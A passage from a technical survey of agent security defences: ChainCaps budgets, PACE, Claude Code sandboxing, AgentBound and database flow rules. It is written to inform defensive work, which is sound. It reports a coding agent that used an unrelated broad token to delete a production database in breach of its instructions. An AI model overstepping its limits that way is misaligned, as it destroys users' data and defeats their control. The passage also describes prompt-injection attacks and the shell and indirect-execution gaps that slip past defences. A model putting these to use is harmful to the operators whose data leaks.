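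The attack figures are harder to accept. CaMeL's control over which calls run doesn't depend on the model, yet attacks succeeded a hundred times as often with gpt-5.6-luna as with Qwen. Some of those attacks may have changed only the calls' arguments, which the fixed program allows. The success rates without a defence are also surprising, because *APPA* (2026), which presents another information-flow system, leaves AgentDojo out of its tests on the grounds that leading models resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks unaided. One row of CaMeL results in Li and colleagues' paper also repeats five numbers from a different defence on a different benchmark, which looks like a copying error. Their tests are better evidence of how much useful work is lost under CaMeL than of how many attacks it stops.

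### ChainCaps: a budget for every value

CaMeL requires operators to build the agent around its interpreter. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a proxy that sits between an ordinary agent and its MCP servers and requires no change to either. The proxy gives every value a budget, the set of sinks the value may still reach.

Each entry in a budget combines an operation with a scope, such as writing files under `/hr`. Permission for one scope includes every narrower scope within it. The operator sets a starting budget Init(*o*) for each source *o*. When a tool *t* makes a result *y* from the values *x₁* to *xₖ*, the proxy computes the new budget with the transfer rule:

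*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x₁*) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*xₖ*)

The symbol ∩ means that only sinks found in every set remain. Pass(*t*) is the largest budget any output of the tool may have.

Suppose the office agent summarises the salary file together with public news about pay in the industry. The summarising tool adds no restriction of its own, so the budgets are:

| | Show to the employee | Write under `/hr` | Write to the shared folder | Email outside the firm |
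|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public news | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass(`summarize`) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Before each call with an effect, the proxy applies the sink rule. It determines which sink the call needs, written Req(*t*, *a*) for tool *t* with arguments *a*, and which values contributed to the arguments. The proxy allows the call only if Req(*t*, *a*) is in the budget of each of those values. The agent can therefore show the summary to the employee, but the proxy blocks it from emailing the summary to a supplier.

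Jiang and colleagues prove a non-amplification theorem, which states that if the proxy allows a call without a special release, the starting budget of every source that contributed to the arguments already included the sink. This holds because each later step takes an intersection of budgets, which can remove sinks but never add one. If a sink is missing from one source's budget, no combination of permitted tools can add it to anything made with that source, so an operator who sets the budgets correctly doesn't have to list the dangerous combinations in advance.

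Budgets are closely related to the labels in Denning's model. A smaller budget is equivalent to a more restrictive label, and intersecting budgets is equivalent to joining labels. Jiang and colleagues argue that budgets are more practical because a system with *m* independent sinks needs 2ᵐ labels to express every possible set of permissions, but only *m* yes-or-no entries in a budget. Their argument holds when labels are levels on a single scale from public to secret. But *m* yes-or-no entries also have 2ᵐ possible combinations, so a budget is a convenient way to write one of those 2ᵐ labels and can't express any more rules than they can. The lists of permitted readers that Costa and colleagues describe are convenient for the same reason.

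Budgets can also help protect the ledger, because deleting or overwriting a file counts as a sink. If the starting budget for invoices doesn't allow changes to `ledger.csv`, the proxy blocks any call to delete the ledger that an invoice has influenced. To keep the weekly update, the operator would have to define adding a line as a separate operation and allow it for invoices.

### The conversation has a budget too

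The theorem depends on knowing which values contributed to a call, but the proxy can't determine this for text that a model writes. ChainCaps therefore keeps a budget for the whole conversation and shrinks it whenever the model receives a more restricted value. Everything the model writes afterwards inherits that budget.

This is the same cautious assumption that FORGE makes, and it has the same drawback. To reduce it, Jiang and colleagues let the operator reset the conversation's budget between tasks. This lowered the share of harmless scenarios that the proxy wrongly blocked from 45% to 20% on a difficult test set.

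A reset could reopen the route through `notes.txt` if files in the shared folder start with a larger budget than the salary file. The table above prevents this by letting salary data go only to `/hr`, where files start with the same small budget. In general, the operator should let a value go only to places whose files start with a budget no larger than the value's own.

ChainCaps also allows deliberate releases of data. A signed token permits one particular call, with one particular history of contributing values, and works only once. The firm could use such a token to send the auditor the total wage bill. An injected call couldn't use the token to send something else.

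APPA tries to save more of the work after a refusal by offering remedies and letting the agent continue in a separate branch. In its tests on three models, none of 720 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks. With enforcement off, they completed at least 90% of tasks, but at least 30% of the attacks succeeded.

### How well the ChainCaps tests support it

Jiang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks. In 56 of them, an attack or an unsafe request could lead restricted data to a forbidden sink, and the other 26 were ordinary work with several tools. Five models did every task three times with ChainCaps and three times without it, using real tools. The first two columns of figures show the share of attacks that succeeded:

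| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ChainCaps | Recorded attacks blocked by ChainCaps | Recorded attacks blocked by simple labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 58.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 24.4% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 31.0% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 59.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 63.1% | 24.4% |

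With ChainCaps, the models still completed between 96% and 100% of the ordinary tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call.

The reduction in successful attacks is large for every model and fits the theorem. But Jiang and colleagues chose the tasks to bring out dangerous combinations, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents leak data in normal use. They also counted an attack as successful if data reached a sink outside its budget. The test therefore measures how well the proxy enforces its own budgets, and an operator whose budgets are wrong would get a worse result. The proxy blocked many of the difficult harmless scenarios, so the 26 ordinary tasks must have been fairly easy for it.

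The last two columns come from a replay, in which Jiang and colleagues fed recorded calls from the tests through different defences. A defence can't block a call that the model never makes, so the share of attacks blocked should be compared with the share that succeeded without a defence. For all five models, the share blocked is close to that figure or somewhat higher. ChainCaps blocked only 24.4% of the attacks recorded from Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, but that model carried out only about a quarter of the attacks when nothing stopped it. The replay figures are consistent with ChainCaps blocking nearly every attack that a model attempted.

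The comparison with simple labels is weaker evidence. Jiang and colleagues modelled Fides as a system with a single scale of labels instead of running it. The real system can also use lists of permitted readers, so it might have blocked more. They also modelled PFI, a system that isolates each function, and that model blocked between 3.0% and 13.7%. Jiang and colleagues say that the replay can't rank complete systems.

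In two smaller tests with other attacks, the proxy blocked all 46 replayed attacks adapted from two existing collections. It also blocked all 14 attempts by testers to defeat it, for example by misusing the release tokens.

### Manifests

The proxy gets its information about tools from manifests. A manifest declares the starting budgets of the data a tool reads, the sinks the tool can reach and the largest budget its output may have. Jiang and colleagues tested how much the quality of these declarations matters:

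| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages in the middle column match 11, 10 and 3 out of 11, so there may have been few attacks. The drop with naive manifests is still too large to ignore, and the simple checklist recovered most of it.

Poor manifests let through more attacks and also stopped more work. In the office example, a manifest could cause either problem by giving all output from `read_file` the same starting budget. If that budget includes outside email, the agent can leak the salaries. If it doesn't, the agent can't quote a supplier's invoice back to them. The manifest has to distinguish between folders to avoid both problems.

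ChainCaps includes a program that checks manifests for common mistakes, such as a scope that covers everything or a source without a budget. If a tool has no manifest, the proxy searches its name and description for keywords and treats a suspected sink as forbidden. In a study of existing tools, this keyword search found every sink but also flagged many harmless tools, so it is useful mainly for writing a first draft of a manifest.

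None of this protects an operator from a dishonest supplier. A tool could secretly query the payroll database and declare that its output may go anywhere. The proxy detects no restricted input, so only the false declaration determines where the data may go. An operator who copies manifests from the servers that need restricting is relying on those servers to describe their tools accurately, much as with MCP's read-only hints.

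Reviewing a tool beforehand also can't always show whether it is safe. Li and colleagues describe two versions of an email add-on with identical code. One comes with instructions for the model to use a fixed template, and the other with instructions to copy a password into the message. They prove that if a reviewer has the same evidence for a safe version and a leaking one, a reliable review cannot exempt either from checks while the agent runs. A reviewer who also examined the instructions might tell these two apart, but rewording can hide the difference.

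### Effects the proxy can't see

With correct manifests, ChainCaps stopped every attack in 7 of the 12 categories. The attacks that still succeeded were concentrated in three others: running code indirectly (a 5% success rate on average, excluding Qwen), instructions hidden in content the agent reads (8%) and leaks through the shell (8%).

In these cases, the agent might write a script that another program runs later, or pass data from one shell command to the next. The proxy detects the permitted write or the single shell call, but not the harmful network request that follows.

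An operator could treat the shell as equivalent to every sink it can reach and refuse to pass it any restricted value. That would stop the agent from handing salary figures to a program, but a program could still open the salary file itself. Jiang and colleagues conclude that closing these gaps requires enforcement below the proxy, in the operating system or the network.

### PACE also checks what the user asked for

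In ChainCaps, public news may go to anyone, whether or not the user wanted to send it. PACE, the system by Li and colleagues, also derives permissions from the user's request. It handles each tool call in four steps:

1. The host freezes the arguments and compares them with values it has already recorded. A match connects the argument to the history of that value.
2. The path check looks for a route from protected data or untrusted text to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it chooses the cheapest way to cut the route, which usually means blocking the call.
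3. The effect check lists what the call would do and compares this with the permissions from the request. Text from a document or a tool can't add to these permissions.
4. The host combines the results of the two checks, then runs, changes or refuses the call and records what happened.

PACE searches what the model writes for values that appeared earlier, including copies in common encodings, instead of treating everything the model writes as dependent on the whole conversation. This avoids much of the overblocking in ChainCaps, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments. If the office agent wrote a salary as "a little over four thousand", PACE's path check could miss it, whereas ChainCaps would still block the email. The matching can also cause false alarms, just as a filter that searches emails for salary figures can.

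Li and colleagues prove that a call can't complete a leak along a recorded route if the path check's cut remains in place and several assumptions about the surrounding software hold. The version they tested doesn't meet that condition in general, because the effect check can restore a call that the path check has blocked. The reason shows in a test where they switched the parts on separately, using Qwen-3.8-27B:

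| Parts switched on | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect check | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| All of PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

By itself, the path check stopped all these attacks, but it also stopped nearly all the work. The effect check stopped almost as many attacks and allowed far more work. The complete system adds a third part that reduces unnecessary refusals. Li and colleagues did not test the version their proof covers, but the second row suggests it would complete few tasks.

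Li and colleagues tested the complete PACE system on eight benchmarks with three models. In 79 comparisons with other defences, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the most successful type of attack worked in 0%, 5.09% and 8.11% of cases with the three models. PACE reduced task completion by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks, but halved it on the smaller AgentDyn sample in the table. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that the sample has a different mixture of tasks, but an operator probably can't count on the smaller loss. The paper reports no figures for delay, and nobody has yet compared PACE with ChainCaps on the same tasks.

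Li and colleagues also had a model search for attacks that would get past PACE, with up to 50 attempts for each of 30 cases. It succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. But they chose only cases in which the attacker's goal lay outside the permissions from the user's request. That is true of 375 of AgentDojo's 629 pairs of task and attack. In the other 254, the user's request already gave the agent permission for the call the attacker wanted. The same would be true for the office agent if a hostile letter made it add a salary to a reply that the employee had asked it to send. The reply would pass the effect check because the tool and recipient were right, and the salary would leak unless PACE recognised the figure.

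## Enforcing limits at the file, network and database

ChainCaps and PACE check a tool call before it runs, so they can miss what a shell command or script does afterwards. An operator can also put the check at the resource. Whichever tool the agent uses to destroy `ledger.csv`, some program eventually has to change that file through the operating system. A check there covers every program that has to pass through it, including ones the operator never thought of.

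### How a sandbox decides

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on a running program. A program can open files and network connections only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which normally lets it do whatever the user who started it may do. These inherited permissions are called ambient authority, and a sandbox reduces them.

Claude Code builds its sandbox on Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or on bubblewrap, an open-source program for Linux. Suppose the agent runs a test script that starts a Python program, which tries to overwrite a file outside the project and then contact a website:

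1. Claude Code starts the script inside the sandbox, with limits on which paths it may read and write.
2. The script starts Python, which inherits those limits, as does anything Python starts.
3. Python asks to open the file for writing. The kernel refuses because the file is not in a writable folder. The wording of the command makes no difference.
4. Python tries to reach the website. It has no direct route to the network and can only connect to a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox.
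5. The proxy looks up the site's name in a list of allowed hosts. If the site is new, the connection normally waits for the user's decision.

A program that ignores the proxy can't connect, even to an allowed host. Most database drivers ignore it, so the design also blocks some legitimate work.

Anthropic says that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Without network limits, a manipulated agent can send out any secret it can read, and without file limits, it can change a file that another program later runs with full access. For the same reason, the sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's own settings and to shell startup files in the project folder, and an operator can't exempt individual files.

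### Defaults and exceptions

In October 2026, the sandbox had these defaults:

| Question | Default |
|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No |
| Where can commands write? | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added |
| What can commands read? | Almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys |
| Which hosts can commands reach? | None until someone approves them |
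| What if the sandbox can't start? | Commands run without it |
| What if a command fails inside it? | The model may ask to run the command again outside |

With the sandbox off, Claude Code still prompts the user before its file tools act outside the project folder. But Anthropic notes that a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user can.

The last two defaults in the table are convenient for a programmer but unsuitable for an operator who relies on the sandbox. One setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and another disables the retry outside it. If a programmer has allowed `Bash(curl *)` to avoid repeated prompts, that rule also approves the retry, so `curl` runs outside the sandbox without a prompt.

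An operator can exempt commands that don't work in the sandbox, such as `docker`, but these then run with the user's full access. Claude Code's file tools, web tools and hooks also run outside the sandbox, as do local MCP servers. For a single boundary around everything, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox's underlying software.

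### The ledger inside the sandbox

Suppose the office operator runs all the agent's file tools and `run_code` inside one sandbox and forbids writes to `ledger.csv`. The restriction is necessary because the ledger is in the agent's working folder, where Claude Code's defaults would allow writing. The four routes to outcome A, the loss of the ledger, now lead to the same check:

| Tool | What the program asks the kernel to do |
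|---|---|
| `delete_file` | Remove the ledger |
| `write_file` | Open the ledger for writing |
| `move_file` | Rename the ledger or replace it |
| `run_code` | Any of these |

In the sandbox, the kernel refuses every write to the ledger, whichever tool attempts it. Deny rules needed separate conditions for three tools and a complete ban on `run_code`. Sandboxing doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do, so the agent can use `run_code` again without putting the ledger at risk. The operator should still test deletion and renaming as well as writing, since sandboxes differ in how they treat each.

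The restriction also blocks the weekly update. To restore it, the operator can add a small program outside the sandbox that, like the handle described earlier, only appends lines to the ledger. The agent would send the program new entries but would have no other way to change the file.

The sandbox doesn't restrict programs that run outside it. If another program in the firm runs scripts from the shared folder every night, the agent could save a script there that deletes the ledger, and the other program would run that script with its own permissions. To prevent this, the operator would have to move the nightly scripts to a folder where the agent can't write.

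### Why salaries can still leave

Outcome B, the leak of salary figures, is harder to prevent this way. Suppose `run_code` has no network access but can read `salaries.csv`. A program can no longer leak the figures by itself, but it can print them. The host adds the output to the conversation, and the model can then put a figure in an email to a supplier. The firm can't block its mail server, because ordinary work depends on it. The kernel can control access to files and addresses, but it doesn't interpret the bytes of an email, so it can't detect a salary in the text.

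A network proxy has the same difficulty. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it allows or blocks connections based on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leak, because anyone can store data there, and that a program may be able to reach a different host by giving the name of a permitted one. Operators who need stronger guarantees can use their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but that proxy would have the same weaknesses as a filter that searches emails for salary figures.

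The sandbox can close the channel by enforcing the split described earlier, with one session for questions about pay and another for writing to suppliers. The kernel would apply each session's limits even to scripts. The two sessions would also need separate conversations, because the kernel doesn't control what is already in the model's context.

### AgentBound: a container for each MCP server

The software behind Claude Code's sandbox can also wrap an MCP server, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for this purpose. Each server has a manifest listing the kinds of access it needs, in a fixed vocabulary modelled partly on Android's app permissions. For example, a server that reads files would declare `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`.

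The manifest states only the general kind of access. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and web addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container, an isolated environment that contains only the approved folders, and a firewall blocks all other addresses. If the agent asks for a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops.

In the paper's main example, an agent writes documentation for a program, using one server to read the code and another to fetch web pages. A tampered tool description contains instructions for the model to empty every file it reads and send the contents to an outside site. AgentBound blocks both actions without having to recognise the instructions as malicious, because the first server can only read the code and the second can only reach the documentation site.

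Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers, then asked the maintainers of 96 of those servers to check the results. The reported accuracy is 80.9%, but 74% of the maintainers never replied. The percentages match 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, so the figure is based on only 21 manifests. In a separate check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and the generated versions matched 28 of them exactly. Most of the differences were missing permissions, which would stop a server from working rather than give it too much access.

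The security tests used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped all the attacks on eight servers, some of the attacks on one, and none on the other five. It blocked a map server that secretly switched to another address. It did not block an attack that changed the recipient of a cryptocurrency transfer, because the payment went through a service the server was allowed to use. An email that contains a salary presents the same problem. The container added a few tenths of a second to server startup and less than a millisecond to each file or network operation.

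### Data Flow Control: rules inside the database

A database has more information about its contents than a kernel does, so it can apply more precise rules. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) proposes Data Flow Control, in which rules govern how a query's results may depend on the stored data. The first version, FlowGuard, enforces these rules by rewriting each query before the database runs it.

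One of their sample rules withholds from public users any result based on fewer than three people. Suppose the firm moves its pay records into a database table and applies a similar rule to the agent. The agent asks for total pay by department:

```
SELECT department, SUM(pay)
FROM salaries
GROUP BY department
```

In simplified form, the database would add a condition to the end:

```
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT employee) >= 3
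```

The database returns totals to the agent only for departments with at least three employees. If the agent asks for each employee's name and pay, it gets nothing, because every row depends on one person. The procedure `wage_total` protected individual salaries by offering a single fixed calculation, whereas this rule lets the agent choose its own queries.

FlowGuard can also restrict changes. In another example, a user's account status may change only from "Created" to "Verified". An accounts table could similarly let an entry go from draft to final but not back. FlowGuard covers queries that read or update data, so the operator would still need ordinary database permissions to prevent deletion.

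Summers and colleagues measured how much time FlowGuard added when enforcing one rule on part of a standard set of database queries. It added almost no time to most queries, while methods that first record where every result came from added at least ten times as much. They did not test FlowGuard with an agent or against attacks.

FlowGuard also checks each query separately, so comparing totals from before and after a hire can still reveal the new employee's pay, as with `wage_total`. Summers and colleagues list rules that cover several queries as an open problem, along with extending the method to tools other than databases. FlowGuard cannot control where the agent sends a figure once it has left the database.

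### The PocketOS deletion

A local sandbox can't limit what a remote service does with a request. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, found this out in spring 2026. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes the account of its founder, Jer Crane:

1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it found that its login details didn't match.
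2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a token, a password for programs, that would let it do so.
3. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over all of Railway's programming interface.
4. The agent made one call, and Railway deleted the volume with the live database on it. Railway asked for no confirmation.
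5. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the account of the other events doesn't depend on it. The agent's instructions also forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent called deleting a volume far worse than running such a command.

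Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the customer has all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery.

Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but only if they had deleted it through its website. Deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. A Railway employee had explained the difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

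### Narrow tokens, delayed deletion and separate backups

Any of three measures would have reduced the damage to PocketOS:

| Measure | Effect of the agent's call | What PocketOS would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| A token limited to web domains | Railway refuses it | Nothing |
| A 48-hour delay | The volume disappears but can be restored | Service until someone restores it |
| Backups elsewhere, beyond the token's reach | Railway deletes the volume | Changes since the last backup, and service during the repair |

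Of the three measures, only the narrow token prevents the deletion. It works even if the agent finds the token in a forgotten file, because Railway checks the limit. But it wouldn't protect against an agent whose job includes deleting volumes, so the other two measures are still worth having.

Delaying a deletion also works better than asking for confirmation. An agent that has decided to delete something can usually supply the confirmation, and automatic scripts rely on calls that run without one. A delay doesn't interrupt the agent or the scripts, but someone has to notice the deletion in time, which is likely for a live database and less likely for an old archive.

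A sandbox with Claude Code's defaults would probably not have helped much. It would have let the agent's commands read the file with the token, and a programmer who uses Railway every day would probably have approved Railway's address. Claude Code can hide a token by giving programs a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to chosen hosts. This makes the token harder to steal, but a deletion request sent to Railway would still work.

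The proxy must also check the operation to limit what a request does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code* describes such a proxy for the web version of the agent, which works with code stored on GitHub. The agent gets its own limited credential. The proxy adds the real GitHub token only after checking, for instance, that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch. An operator can use this method when a service offers only broad tokens.

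*Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) reports that anyone with the login details for a Prisma Postgres database can read and change all of it, because the provider offers no way to restrict a login to certain tables or to read-only access. A proxy would restrict an agent that never sees the login details, but not someone who steals them.

Railway's customers faced that risk in October 2026. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that an attacker broke into Railway's systems and decrypted some of the variables customers had stored there, affecting up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Such variables often hold database passwords and access keys. Railway cancelled tokens for its own service issued before the attack, but it could not cancel passwords to other companies' databases. Datta advised Prisma's customers to replace theirs, and warned that creating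 a new password does not disable the old one.
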